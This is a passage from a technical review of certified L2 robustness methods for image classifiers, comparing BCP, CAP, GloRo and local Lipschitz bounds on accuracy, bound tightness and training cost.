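| Clip-and-rescale | $n$ per pass, at most $n^2$ |
| Bisection on $t$ | $n$ per halving of the interval |
| Sorting the values $d_i/\lvert c_i\rvert$ | $n\log n$ |

Neuron $i$ reaches its limit at $t = d_i/|c_i|$. After sorting these values, running totals of $d_i^2$ and $c_i^2$ show between which two the solution lies. If $I$ is the set of neurons at their limits there, then

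$$t = \sqrt{\frac{\rho^2 - \sum_{i\in I} d_i^2}{\sum_{i\notin I} c_i^2}} .$$

In the example, the three values are 0.2, 1 and 1. Only the first neuron reaches its limit, so $t = \sqrt{0.96/2} = 0.693$.

Clip-and-rescale can need all $n$ passes if the limits are chosen so that each pass clips only one neuron. For the 512 penultimate neurons of the CIFAR-10 networks with fully connected hidden layers, that would take about 262,000 coordinate updates per class, as many as there are multiplications in one 512-by-512 layer. Lee and colleagues assume in their estimate of computation that the number of passes is far smaller than $n$. If so, sorting would bring little benefit, because each pass over 512 numbers takes little compute. Sorting would be more useful as a guarantee against rare slow cases when certifying wide networks.

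### Earlier solutions in the optimisation literature

Seven years before BCP, *Path Finding I* (2013), a paper on linear programming by Yin Tat Lee and Aaron Sidford, included a routine for optimizing a linear objective over the intersection of a ball and a box. The routine clips the coordinate that violates its limit most, rescales the others and repeats. Its total work is nearly proportional to $n$. BCP's algorithm instead clips all violating coordinates at once.

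A later paper by the same two researchers, *Solving Linear Programs with Sqrt(rank) Linear System Solves* (2019), solves a closely related problem, in which a single norm combines the L2 and L-infinity norms. Its method sorts the ratios of the objective's coefficients to the limits and uses running totals. The work grows like $n\log n$, but on parallel hardware the number of successive steps grows only like $\log n$. This would suit a graphics processor that handles many classes and images at once.

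Work on projections uses a similar reduction. A projection finds the point of a set closest to a given point, so its objective is quadratic rather than linear. *A unified approach for projections onto the intersection of ℓ1 and ℓ2* (2019) reduces projection onto the intersection of an L1 ball and an L2 ball to finding the root of one piecewise quadratic function. As in the equation for $t$, the root has a closed form once the right interval is known. The paper offers bisection and Newton methods, with or without sorting. Without sorting, the work grows like $n\log n$ in the worst case and roughly linearly in the paper's experiments.

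The equation for $t$ can be solved in linear time without sorting, even in the worst case. *L1 Projections with Box Constraints* (2010) credits Megiddo and colleagues with a linear-time method for quadratic problems whose variables have their own limits and interact only through a shared constraint, and a similar method works here. Testing the median of the values $d_i/|c_i|$ shows which half contains the solution, and running totals can account for the discarded half. The total work is then $n + n/2 + n/4 + \dots$, which is less than $2n$ steps, apart from a constant factor for finding the medians.

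### The worst-translated logit

After solving one problem for each wrong class, BCP combines the results into a single logit vector. Let $M_m$ be the smallest margin against class $m$ over the intersection, and let $\zeta$ be the unperturbed logits. The worst-translated logit $\bar\zeta$ leaves the correct logit unchanged and raises each wrong one by the largest possible loss of margin:

$$\bar\zeta_y = \zeta_y, \qquad \bar\zeta_m = \zeta_m + (\zeta_y - \zeta_m) - M_m = \zeta_y - M_m .$$

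The gap between the correct logit and each wrong logit then equals the smallest margin. The input is certified if the correct logit is strictly the largest entry of $\bar\zeta$.

For example, suppose the last layer of the three-neuron network has three classes. The correct class has a constant logit of 3. Wrong class P has logit $5.5 - a_1 - a_2 - a_3$, so the margin against it is the same as in the earlier example. Wrong class Q has logit $a_2 + a_3 - 3$. Let the upper limits of the box be (1.2, 3, 3).

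| | Correct class | Class P | Class Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed logit | 3 | 1.3 | 1 |
| Smallest margin | – | 0.114 | 0.586 |
| Worst-translated logit | 3 | 2.886 | 2.414 |

The margin against Q is smallest at (0.2, 2.707, 2.707), where the second and third neurons are high, and the margin against P is smallest where they are low. No point in the intersection produces both worst-case logits, because the logits of P and Q always add up to $2.5 - a_1$ there, which is at most 2.5, while their worst-case values add up to 5.3.

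The vector is still useful because it bounds the training loss. The usual loss for classification, cross-entropy, depends only on the margins:

$$L(\zeta, y) = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{m\ne y} e^{-(\zeta_y - \zeta_m)}\Big).$$

Each term in the sum grows as its margin falls. Replacing every margin with its own minimum therefore gives a sum at least as large as any point in the outer bound can produce:

$$\max_{a}\; L(\zeta(a), y) \;\le\; L(\bar\zeta, y).$$

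In the three-class example, the loss is 0.276 at the unperturbed input. Its maximum over the intersection is 0.655, at the point where the margin against P is smallest. The worst-translated logit gives an upper bound of 0.896. With two classes, the bound would be exact because there would be only one margin.

With $C$ classes, the bound on the loss exceeds the true maximum loss over the outer bound by at most $\log(C-1)$. Some point in the outer bound attains the smallest margin $M$, so the true maximum is at least $\log(1 + e^{-M})$, while the bound is at most $\log(1 + (C-1)e^{-M})$. The excess can be as large as 2.2 for ten classes and 5.3 for the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet. This excess affects only the training loss. Certification checks separately that each margin's minimum is positive, so it doesn't matter whether the minima occur at the same point.

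Other losses can use the same margins. Leino and colleagues, in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, keep the unperturbed logits and add one artificial class, whose logit is the largest of the raised wrong logits, computed from Lipschitz constants alone. Huang and colleagues use the extra class in some experiments but keep the box constraint when computing its logit. In the three-class example, the artificial class would have logit 2.886 and the loss would be 0.793. This is above the true maximum of 0.655, but the extra class does not always give an upper bound. If two wrong classes have identical weights, their margins fall together, but the artificial class counts the fall only once.

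### The training loss and its schedules

BCP trains on a mixture of the losses for the unperturbed and worst-translated logits, averaged over the training images:

$$J = \mathbb E\big[(1-\lambda)\,L(\zeta, y) + \lambda\,L(\bar\zeta, y)\big].$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the share of training images that BCP fails to certify is at most $J/\log 2$. This is because an uncertified image has at least one smallest margin of zero or below, so its worst-translated loss is at least $\log 2 \approx 0.693$. With $\lambda$ below 1, this bound can fail because a low loss at the unperturbed input can offset a high worst-case loss.

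The box also reduces the pressure that this loss puts on the spectral norms. At the exact minimum, a small increase in $\rho$ lowers the margin at a rate of $\rho/t$, compared with $\|c\|_2$ for the ball alone. The box makes $t$ larger, which reduces the rate from 1.73 to 1.44 in the three-neuron example and from 10 to 2.24 in the example with 95 dead neurons. This is how BCP eases the penalty on the global Lipschitz constant that Lee and colleagues criticise in earlier methods.

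To keep early training stable, BCP increases both $\varepsilon$ and $\lambda$ gradually, as Gowal and colleagues did with IBP. After a warm-up of ordinary training at $\lambda = 0$, it raises $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 and the radius $\varepsilon$ from 0 to its target. At $\varepsilon = 0$, the ball is a single point, so the two losses are equal.

| Dataset | Warm-up (epochs) | Ramp-up (epochs) | Listed total (epochs) |
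|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 20 | 60 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 121 | 100 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 2 | 50 | 100 |

The CIFAR-10 figures cannot all be right, because the ramp-up would end at epoch 131 of a 100-epoch run. The listed learning-rate reductions also start after epoch 131, which suggests that the 100-epoch total is wrong.

Lee and colleagues tested different starting and final values of $\lambda$ on CIFAR-10, using the network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers. They averaged three trained networks for each setting. The starting value made almost no difference. With a final value of 1, certified accuracy stayed between 49.7% and 50.0% for starting values from 0.01 to 1. This is plausible if $\varepsilon$ is still small at that stage, since the two losses are then nearly equal. The final value mattered much more, as the results for a starting value of 0.01 show:

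| Final $\lambda$ | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66.09 | 60.00 | 49.95 |
| 0.9 | 66.91 | 60.50 | 49.41 |
| 0.5 | 69.96 | 61.19 | 42.70 |
| 0.01 | 71.20 | 59.57 | 20.69 |

Lowering the final $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.01 raises ordinary accuracy by about five percentage points and lowers certified accuracy by 29 points. PGD accuracy changes by less than two points across the four settings. Apparently, a weight of only 1% on the worst-case loss makes the network about as resistant to PGD as full weight does. The larger weight mostly makes that resistance provable with BCP's bounds.

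## What the intersection costs and what it gains in trained networks

BCP repeats its recursion for every training image in every epoch, and the computation required limits which networks it can train. Its benefit is harder to measure, because a network trained with the box adapts to it. Lee and colleagues measured training times, how much the margins tightened, and certified accuracy, and later papers add comparisons that theirs lacked.

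### Operation counts

For a layer with $n$ inputs and $n$ neurons, multiplying the weight matrix by a vector takes $n^2$ multiplications, the same number as an ordinary forward pass through the layer.

| Computation | Multiplications per layer | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the ball (ordinary forward pass) | $n^2$ | for every image |
| Radius of the ball (power iteration) | $2n^2$ per round | after every weight update |
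| Row norms | $n^2$ | after every weight update |
| Interval arithmetic | $2n^2$ | for every image |
| Intersection of the two boxes | about $n$, plus two comparisons per neuron | for every image |
| Smallest margin (penultimate layer only) | a few times $n$ per pass | for every image and wrong class |

In their supplement, Lee and colleagues add up the main terms to $6n^2$ with one round of power iteration and conclude that BCP takes about six times as long as ordinary training. Their sum counts the power iteration and the row norms again for every image, although these depend only on the weights. A batch of 50 images shares them, which reduces the count to about $3n^2$ per image. After training, the weights are fixed and these terms are computed only once, so certifying an image takes about as much arithmetic as three forward passes, plus the search for the smallest margins.

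The search adds little arithmetic. A forward pass through the CIFAR-10 network with four convolutional and three fully connected layers, which Lee and colleagues call 4C3F, takes about 16 million multiplications. One pass of clip-and-rescale processes about 4,600 numbers, one for each of 512 neurons in each of nine wrong classes. Memory is the greater burden, because each wrong class needs its own point in the penultimate layer and training must store the intermediate points to compute gradients.

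### Training and certification times

Lee and colleagues compared the speed of BCP with CAP, which Wong and colleagues published in 2018. CAP replaces each ReLU with a convex set of input and output pairs, which turns certification into a linear program. It then bounds the answer using the program's dual, a second linear program. Every permitted solution to the dual gives a sound bound, so CAP doesn't have to find the best one, but it still needs far more computation than a ball or box bound.

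Both methods ran on a Titan X graphics card with batches of 50 images, except on Tiny ImageNet, where BCP used batches of 5.

| Dataset | Network | CAP (seconds per epoch) | BCP (seconds per epoch) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4C3F | 689 | 57.5 | 12.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4C3F | 645 | 53.0 | 12.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | 6C2F | 1,369 | 56.5 | 24.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide residual network | 1,121 (two cards) | 89.5 | 12.5 |
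| Tiny ImageNet | 8C2F | – | 3,268 | – |

Ordinary training of 4C3F on CIFAR-10 took about 8 seconds per epoch, and BCP took 6.6 times as long. This is close to the predicted factor of six, but probably by coincidence. A forward pass through 6C2F takes about 2.1 times as many multiplications as one through 4C3F, yet BCP's epoch was only 7% longer, so arithmetic cannot have been the main limit on its speed. The GPU probably spent most of the time starting many small operations. Larger batches reduce this overhead, and a batch size of 128 cut BCP's epoch on the wide residual network to 61.1 seconds. CAP did not have enough memory for larger batches.

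On Tiny ImageNet, CAP did not fit in memory. BCP did, but it took 3,268 seconds per epoch, or almost four days for the listed 100 epochs.

In *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, Leino and colleagues timed both methods again alongside their own, GloRo, which uses only the ball. They ran everything on a newer GPU, an RTX 3080, except CAP, which ran on a Titan RTX. The table gives their results for 6C2F on CIFAR-10. Each total time is the product of the second and third columns.

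| Training method | Seconds per epoch | Epochs | Total training time | Training memory per image (MB) | Certifying 10,000 test images (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.8 | 115 | 3.5 minutes | 2.5 | – |
| GloRo | 3.3 | 800 | 44 minutes | 2.6 | 0.2 |
| BCP | 47.5 | 200 | 2.6 hours | 12.7 | 5.8 |
| CAP | 516.8 | 60 | 8.6 hours | 100.9 | 2,515.6 |

BCP is 26 times slower per epoch than ordinary training here, compared with 6.6 times in the earlier measurement. Part of the difference may come from different batch sizes and software, since BCP ran in PyTorch and ordinary training in TensorFlow. BCP is 11 times faster than CAP per epoch but only about three times faster in total, because CAP trained for fewer epochs. It was also about three times faster on MNIST at radius 1.58, where both trained for 60 epochs. BCP's 200 epochs are also enough to fit its published CIFAR-10 schedule.

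The advantage is much larger in certification, where BCP was more than 400 times faster than CAP. GloRo was even faster because it doesn't need a box. Randomized smoothing took more than ten hours to certify the same test images.

The box adds the most overhead on Tiny ImageNet. Leino and colleagues measured 715 MB of training memory per image for BCP, compared with 6.7 MB for ordinary training and 7.3 MB for GloRo. A likely cause is that BCP searches for the smallest margin against each of the 199 wrong classes.

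### How much the box reduces the loss of margin

Lee and colleagues measure tightness by the amounts that BCP adds to the wrong logits to form the worst-translated logit. Let $t_m(x; y)$ be the largest possible loss of margin against class $m$ when $y$ is the correct class. For an image $x$ and $C$ classes, their measure is the average

$$\tau(x) = \frac{1}{C(C-1)}\sum_{y}\sum_{m\ne y} t_m(x; y).$$

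With the ball alone, each term is $\rho_{K-1}\|w_y - w_m\|_2$, so $\tau$ is the same for every image. Adding the box makes $\tau$ vary from image to image and never increases it. On average, $\tau$ fell by 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet.

With the ball alone, the loss of margin is proportional to the radius $\varepsilon$. Intersecting the ball with the box therefore reduces the loss on CIFAR-10 by as much as cutting the radius from 36/255 to 19.5/255 would with the ball alone in the same network. On Tiny ImageNet, the equivalent radius is 26.9/255.

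These percentages do not directly measure how many more images can be certified. The average covers all pairs of classes, including those in which $y$ is not the image's class, while a certificate usually depends on the one or two wrong classes with the highest logits. A tighter bound also adds no certificate for an image whose margin already exceeded the ball's bound.

A reviewer of the paper by Lee and colleagues made the more basic objection that removing the box constraint from BCP must loosen the bound, so only the size of the difference is informative. That difference was measured on networks trained with the box. Such training puts less pressure on the network to keep its spectral norms small, so the ball's bound is looser in these networks than in networks trained for the ball.

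Lee and colleagues report in their supplement that the product of the spectral norms up to the penultimate layer was 17.2% larger in a network trained with the box than in one trained without it. They present this as a benefit, since a less constrained network can fit the data better. The larger product also means that part of the reduction in $\tau$ removes looseness that training with the box had allowed. If the 17.2% applies to the CIFAR-10 network and the last layers are equally steep, the average loss of margin with the box is $1.172 \times 0.542 \approx 0.64$ times that of the ball-trained network, a reduction of 36% instead of 45.8%.

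Measurements on GloRo networks suggest the same. Leino and colleagues searched for the steepest slope of any margin within the perturbation sets of 100 random test images. In their MNIST network with ReLUs, the steepest slopes they found averaged 2.1, while the global upper bound from the spectral norms was 3.2. A perfect local Lipschitz constant would therefore have been at most about a third smaller than the global bound. The box can gain somewhat more, because the slope need not stay at its steepest across the whole perturbation set. Still, 55.4% seems high for a network trained with the ball alone.

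Training also tightens the ball far more than intersecting it with the box does. In an ordinarily trained MNIST network, the global bound was about 54,000 and the average steepest local slope was 17.1, so the bound was more than 3,000 times too large for a typical image. In the GloRo network, the ratio of the bound to the slope was about 1.5.

The reviewer asked for a comparison with IBP under L2 perturbations instead. On a fixed network, that comparison would have the same flaw, since BCP's box is never wider than IBP's. Lee and colleagues responded by training networks with IBP and comparing their accuracy, and the reviewer found the improvement large. According to the meta-review, their reply settled the early concerns about the experimental comparisons, and all the reviewers agreed to a weak accept.

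### Certified accuracy in 2020

The table shows Lee and colleagues' published results for 6C2F on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255. They took the CAP network from its developers.

| Training method | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) | PGD minus certified (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.4 | 7.7 |
| Lipschitz-Margin Training | 63.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 20.2 |
| CAP | 60.1 | 56.2 | 50.9 | 5.3 |
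| BCP | 65.7 | 60.8 | 51.3 | 9.5 |

BCP certifies 13 percentage points more images than Lipschitz-Margin Training, which uses only the ball, and more than twice as many as IBP, which uses only the box. These were strong results for a deterministic method in 2020, but later networks certify considerably more.

The lead over CAP is only 0.4 points, or 43 of the 10,000 test images, which is less than the statistical uncertainty of either figure. CAP was ahead on the other two CIFAR-10 networks, with 50.3% against 49.6% on 4C3F and 51.6% against 50.3% on the wide residual network. BCP's advantages on this dataset are its speed and its ordinary accuracy, which was about four to six points higher on all three networks.

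On MNIST at radius 1.58, BCP certified 48.0%, CAP 44.0% and Lipschitz-Margin Training 40.6%. The MNIST network that Lee and colleagues released certifies slightly more, 48.2%. On Tiny ImageNet, BCP reached 28.8% accuracy and certified 20.1%, which Lee and colleagues believed to be the first deterministic L2 result above the trivial level on this dataset. IBP and Lipschitz-Margin Training produced networks that put every image in the same class.

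A small gap between PGD and certified accuracy (last column of the table) does not make a network good, because training can close the gap by giving up accuracy until the bound is tight for the network. IBP has a smaller gap than BCP, but its network classifies only a third of the images correctly. CAP has the smallest gap, but its ordinary accuracy is lower than that of either BCP or Lipschitz-Margin Training.

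IBP is also a weak representative of interval-based methods. Huang and colleagues ran CROWN-IBP, which combines interval bounds with a tighter linear bound, on the same CIFAR-10 network, and it certified 41.9% with settings chosen for L-infinity perturbations. The large improvement that satisfied the reviewer is therefore mainly evidence that plain IBP is unsuited to L2 perturbations.

Lee and colleagues also certified their networks at radii other than the one used in training. BCP's certified accuracy fell almost linearly as the radius grew, while CAP's dropped sharply beyond the training radius. With an MNIST training radius of 2, CAP failed to train a robust network. BCP's gradual decline would be expected from a ball bound, because the ball's radius is proportional to $\varepsilon$. CAP's drop does not prove that its networks lose robustness so suddenly, since its bound may also loosen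 quickly at larger radii.

### The same ball with another loss

The 13-point difference between Lipschitz-Margin Training and BCP may not come entirely from the box. The most direct test is to remove the box and keep the rest of the training procedure. Lee and colleagues did this for 4C3F on CIFAR-10, with seven training radii from 30/255 to 42/255 and certification always at 36/255. Networks trained with the box had the best trade-off between ordinary and certified accuracy. This is evidence that the box helps, but they published the result only as a graph, for one network and one loss.

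GloRo shows how well the ball bound can perform with a different loss, which adds one artificial class instead of raising every wrong logit. Suppose the correct logit is 10, one wrong logit is 5, eight others are 3, and every margin can fall by 4. The closest wrong logit then reaches 9 and the others reach 7, all below 10, so the input is certified. If the loss raises all the wrong logits, it is 0.57, and about half of that comes from the eight classes that don't threaten the certificate. With GloRo's extra class, whose logit is 9, the loss is 0.32, nearly all of it from the closest competitor.

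Leino and colleagues tried a second loss, modelled on the adversarial training method TRADES. This loss is the ordinary classification loss plus a weighted penalty on how much the extra class changes the predicted probabilities. The next table compares the certified accuracy of the ReLU networks from both versions with BCP's, and repeats the box's average reduction in $\tau$.

| Dataset | Reduction in $\tau$ from the box (%) | BCP certified (%) | GloRo certified, cross-entropy (%) | GloRo certified, TRADES (%) |
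|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 55.4 | 47.9 | 50.1 | 51.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.8 | 51.3 | 49.3 | 51.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 25.3 | 20.1 | 13.2 | 15.6 |

On CIFAR-10, training with the ball and cross-entropy gains 11 of the 13 points of certified accuracy that separate Lipschitz-Margin Training from BCP, and its ordinary accuracy is 70.7%, compared with BCP's 65.7%. The TRADES version comes within 0.3 points of BCP's certified accuracy, with an ordinary accuracy of 67.9%. Both versions beat BCP on MNIST but stay behind it on Tiny ImageNet, where training with the ball alone still produces a useful network, although Lipschitz-Margin Training had failed completely.

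The two training setups differ in more than the loss. On CIFAR-10, Leino and colleagues trained for 800 epochs at a radius 10% larger than the one they certified, while Lee and colleagues trained at the target radius. Leino and colleagues also removed one convolutional and one fully connected layer from the Tiny ImageNet network. The results still show that a ball can certify far more than the 38.1% that Lipschitz-Margin Training achieved.

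The table shows that tightness alone does not determine certified accuracy. The box tightens the margins most on MNIST, where BCP has lower certified accuracy than GloRo, and least on Tiny ImageNet, where BCP has its largest lead.

Experiments by Huang and colleagues help to separate the two influences. Their method keeps BCP's box and also uses it to shrink the ball, and they trained it with both GloRo's loss and BCP's. Compared with BCP's loss, GloRo's gave certified accuracy 7.1 points higher on MNIST, 3.0 points lower on CIFAR-10 with 6C2F, and 7.5 points lower on Tiny ImageNet. BCP itself likewise trails the cross-entropy version of GloRo on MNIST and leads it on the other two datasets. The choice of loss may therefore explain most of BCP's lead on Tiny ImageNet and its deficit on MNIST.

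Holding GloRo's loss fixed better isolates the effect of the bounds. Adding the box and the smaller ball raised certified accuracy by 5.7 points on MNIST and 2.0 on CIFAR-10, and left it unchanged on Tiny ImageNet, which is the order we would expect from the reductions in $\tau$. Ordinary accuracy rose by three to six points on all three datasets. Tighter bounds therefore help, but by much less than the comparison between BCP and Lipschitz-Margin Training suggests. These gains also include the effect of shrinking the ball, so the box alone probably contributed less.

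Most of the benefit comes from using the tighter bound during training. When Huang and colleagues applied their bound to a network already trained with BCP, certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. Training with the bound raised it to 54.3%. They also found that the BCP network had fewer neurons with varying output over the perturbation set than either an ordinarily trained network or their own. BCP training apparently produces many neurons whose output is constant over that set, which keeps the box narrow.

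### Whether a certificate needs local information

Lee and colleagues favor the box because, they argue, a global Lipschitz constant restricts the network too much. Leino and colleagues prove that, in principle, it need not. If local Lipschitz constants can certify a classifier at every point of a finite set, another function makes the same predictions on those points and can be certified at all of them with its global constant.

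The proof constructs this function. Two points that have different classes and are both robust at radius $\varepsilon$ must be more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, because otherwise their midpoint would belong to both classes. The proof assigns each input the class of the nearest point in the set, so the boundary between classes lies more than $\varepsilon$ from every point in the set. For two classes, the new function is the signed distance to this boundary divided by $\varepsilon$, positive on one side and negative on the other. Its Lipschitz constant is at most $1/\varepsilon$, so a permitted perturbation changes its value by at most 1, while its absolute value at every point in the set is greater than 1.

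For example, suppose two points on a line, at 0 and 1, have different classes, and $\varepsilon = 0.4$. The function $(x - 0.5)/0.4$ has its boundary at 0.5 and equals −1.25 at the first point and 1.25 at the second. A perturbation of 0.4 changes it by exactly 1, so both points are certified.

The theorem weakens the argument that certificates require local information, but the box can still be useful in practice. The constructed function is a nearest-neighbour classifier built from the classes of all the points, and nothing guarantees that it would classify new images well. The theorem also does not show that training can find a ReLU network close to this function.

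The theorem also concerns the true global Lipschitz constant, whereas the ball uses a product of spectral norms that may be larger. For GloRo's ReLU network on Tiny ImageNet, the product bound was 7.7, and the steepest slope a search found anywhere was 3.3. The search may have missed steeper slopes, particularly with so many input values. On MNIST the two figures were 3.2 and 3.0, so the product was almost exact.

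## Making the ball itself smaller

BCP computes its ball from global spectral norms and uses the box to cut it only in the penultimate layer. Huang and colleagues use the box in earlier layers to find neurons whose outputs cannot change near the given image, and delete those neurons to shrink the ball. Other work builds networks from orthogonal layers and norm-preserving activations, for which the product of the spectral norms already has little slack.

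### Deleting neurons that cannot change

If the box shows that a neuron is dead throughout the perturbation set, its output is constant there, so it adds nothing to the distance between two activation vectors. Let $V_k$ be the set of neurons in layer $k$ whose outputs can vary within the box bounds, with $V_0$ containing every input coordinate. Let $\hat W_k$ be the submatrix of $W_k$ with rows in $V_k$ and columns in $V_{k-1}$.

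Take any two inputs in the perturbation set, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between their activations in layer $k$, restricted to $V_k$. The entries outside $V_k$ are zero, and ReLU never increases distances, so

$$\|\delta_k\|_2 \le \|\hat W_k\,\delta_{k-1}\|_2 \le \|\hat W_k\|_2\,\|\delta_{k-1}\|_2 .$$

Applying this from the input onwards gives a ball radius for this particular image:

$$\rho_k = \varepsilon\prod_{i=1}^{k}\|\hat W_i\|_2 .$$

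The new radius is never larger than the global one, because deleting rows and columns cannot raise a spectral norm. Let $A$ be what remains of a matrix $W$. Given a vector $u$ for the remaining columns, put zeros in the deleted positions to obtain a longer vector $\tilde u$ with the same L2 norm. The entries of $Au$ are some of the entries of $W\tilde u$, so

$$\|Au\|_2 \le \|W\tilde u\|_2 \le \|W\|_2\,\|u\|_2 .$$

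In the earlier example of a neuron with 100 unit weights and 95 dead inputs, BCP's ball grew to radius 10. Deleting the 95 columns for the dead inputs leaves a row of norm $\sqrt5$, so the radius is 2.24, which is also the exact value over the intersection of the ball and box.

Which neurons are deleted matters more than how many. For the matrix diag(3, 2, 1), deleting the second and third neurons leaves the norm at 3, while deleting only the first lowers it to 2. Huang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has more varying neurons than BCP's but a smaller bound. They infer that training removes the rows and columns that contribute most to the norm and leaves the others free to vary.

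Deletion doesn't help when a layer has no constant neurons. In the earlier network with two diagonal matrices, every neuron stays active, so the radius remains 100 instead of 1. A ReLU that stays active is the identity, so one could merge the weight matrices on either side of it before taking the norm. Huang and colleagues rejected this because, when some neurons are always active and others can switch, the bound becomes a sum of several norms, which can exceed the global bound. For example, with two identity matrices, one neuron that is always active and one that can switch, the sum is 1 + 1 = 2, while the global bound is 1.

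The published algorithm first computes the box for every layer, using balls with the global radii, and then deletes neurons. Alternating the two steps would also be sound. A smaller ball in one layer would give a narrower box in the next, which might reveal more constant neurons.

### A ReLU with a learned ceiling

An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. Huang and colleagues add a ceiling $\theta_i$ for each neuron, which the network learns along with its weights:

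$$\mathrm{ReLU}\theta(v) = \min\big(\theta_i,\ \max(0, v)\big).$$

This function still never increases distances, and the interval rule still applies to its two limits. A neuron is now constant if its upper limit is at most zero or its lower limit is at least $\theta_i$, and the method deletes it in either case.

Their appendix works through a small network with $W_1 = W_2 = \mathrm{diag}(3, 2, 1)$, output row $W_3 = (1, 1, 1)$ and every ceiling equal to 1. The input is $x = (1, -1, 0)$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$. The global bound is $3 \cdot 3 \cdot \sqrt3 = 9\sqrt3 \approx 15.6$. The box gives these ranges:

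| Neuron | Before first activation | After it | Before second activation | After it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 to 3.3 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | −2.2 to −1.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.1 |

Only the third neuron varies in each layer. Each reduced matrix has a single nonzero entry, 1, so the local bound is $1 \cdot 1 \cdot 1 = 1$. This bound is exact because raising the third input by 0.1 raises the output by 0.1.

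Most of the reduction comes from the ceiling. With ordinary ReLUs, only the second neuron would be constant, and the local bound would be $3 \cdot 3 \cdot \sqrt2 \approx 12.7$. But the ceiling also changes the function. With ordinary ReLUs, the output still depends on the first input value, so the true slope near this input is about 9.1.

To encourage constant neurons, Huang and colleagues add a sparsity loss. For a neuron whose input lies between $l$ and $u$, it is

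$$\max(0, u) + \lambda_\theta\max(0, \theta - l).$$

The first term is zero for a dead neuron, and the second is zero for a neuron held at its ceiling. If $\lambda_\theta = 1$ and the neuron can vary, the loss equals $\theta + (u - l)$. Minimizing it then favors a narrow interval and a low ceiling, but doesn't push the interval towards either flat part of the activation. With their choice of $\lambda_\theta = 0.1$, moving the interval down lowers the loss, so the neuron tends to die. This may be why they found a smaller weight on the second term improved performance.

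The sparsity loss had a weight of zero on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so it did not affect those results. On Tiny ImageNet, a weight of 0.01 raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%, and a weight of 0.1 lowered it to 19.8%.

### Gains in trained networks

On CIFAR-10 with 6C2F, training with the local bound raised certified accuracy three points above BCP's, to 54.3%, while applying the bound to an already trained BCP network raised it only half a point. Training with the bound raised ordinary accuracy from 65.7% to 70.7%. The 54.3% is the best of three runs, which averaged 54.0%. The training schedules also differed. Huang and colleagues trained for 800 epochs at a radius about 10% larger than the one they certified, while the BCP figure comes from Lee and colleagues' shorter training at the target radius.

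The Lipschitz bounds of different 6C2F networks suggest why training matters so much:

| Training method | Global bound | Average local bound | Reduction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,520,000,000 | 481,000,000 | 68 |
| Adversarial | 22,700 | 18,500 | 19 |
| BCP | 11.35 | 11.08 | 2 |
| With the local bound | 7.89 | 6.68 | 15 |

Deletion removes two thirds of the bound for the ordinary network, but the remaining bound is far too large to certify anything. The adversarially trained network also has a certified accuracy of zero, although it withstands PGD on 70.8% of the test images. In BCP's network, deletion hardly changes the bound, which is consistent with the small gain from applying deletion after training.

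The network trained with the local bound also has the smallest global bound, and that global bound alone certifies 51.0% of the test images, nearly as many as BCP certifies with its box. Using local information at test time adds another 3.3 percentage points, so much of its benefit comes from the weights learned in training.

Huang and colleagues also compared their approach with applying a strong verifier after training. They trained a 4C3F network adversarially, with an added penalty on unstable ReLUs, and certified it with alpha-beta-CROWN, which combines linear bounds with a search over neuron states. The verifier certified 51.1% of the images in about 150 GPU hours. With their own method, a 4C3F network reached 53.5%, and they report a time of seven minutes for the whole test set.

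### A separate norm for every image

The global bound needs one spectral norm per layer, while the local bound needs one per layer for each image, because each image has its own set of constant neurons. For the second-last layer of 6C2F, power iteration took 137 rounds on average to converge.

At test time, the global bound certifies 51.0% of images. PGD causes errors on another 35.2%, so no certificate of a correct prediction can exist for them. Only the remaining 13.8% need a local bound, which certifies about a quarter of them and leaves the rest undecided.

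This shortcut isn't available during training. On one V100 GPU, Huang and colleagues' method took 69.8 seconds per epoch for 6C2F, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo. To reduce the number of rounds of power iteration, they store the resulting vector for every image and layer and continue from it in the next epoch. For 6C2F, the stored vectors contain about 114,000 numbers per image, or roughly 11 GB for the 50,000 training images at two bytes per number.

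Starting from random vectors saves this memory but can ruin the training:

| Starting vector | Rounds | Accuracy (%) | PGD accuracy (%) | Certified accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7 | 69.0 | 0.5 |
| Random | 5 | 73.7 | 66.8 | 46.0 |
| Random | 10 | 72.0 | 65.8 | 51.6 |
| Saved | 2 | 70.7 | 64.8 | 54.3 |

With too few rounds, power iteration underestimates the norms during training, and the network can lower its loss by exploiting this error instead of reducing the norms. At test time the iteration converges to the true norms, and the certificates fail. Ordinary accuracy and PGD accuracy don't reveal this problem, since both are highest in the run whose certificates failed.

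The certificates also depend on power iteration, which Huang and colleagues stop when the vector changes by at most 0.001 between rounds. Gram iteration would guarantee an upper bound, but it needs the whole matrix, and deleting different neurons at different positions destroys the repeated structure that makes a convolution efficient to compute with.

### Orthogonal layers and MaxMin

The absolute value shows how a ReLU network makes the product of norms loose. Such a network can compute it as

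$$|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x).$$

A two-layer ReLU network can compute the absolute value of $x$ with weights 1 and −1 in the first layer and 1 and 1 in the second. Both layers have spectral norm $\sqrt2$, so the product of the norms gives a Lipschitz bound of 2, although the true constant is 1. Deleting dead neurons fixes this when the input ball excludes zero. At $x = 2$ with $\varepsilon = 1$, for example, the second neuron outputs zero throughout the ball, and removing it reduces both norms to 1.

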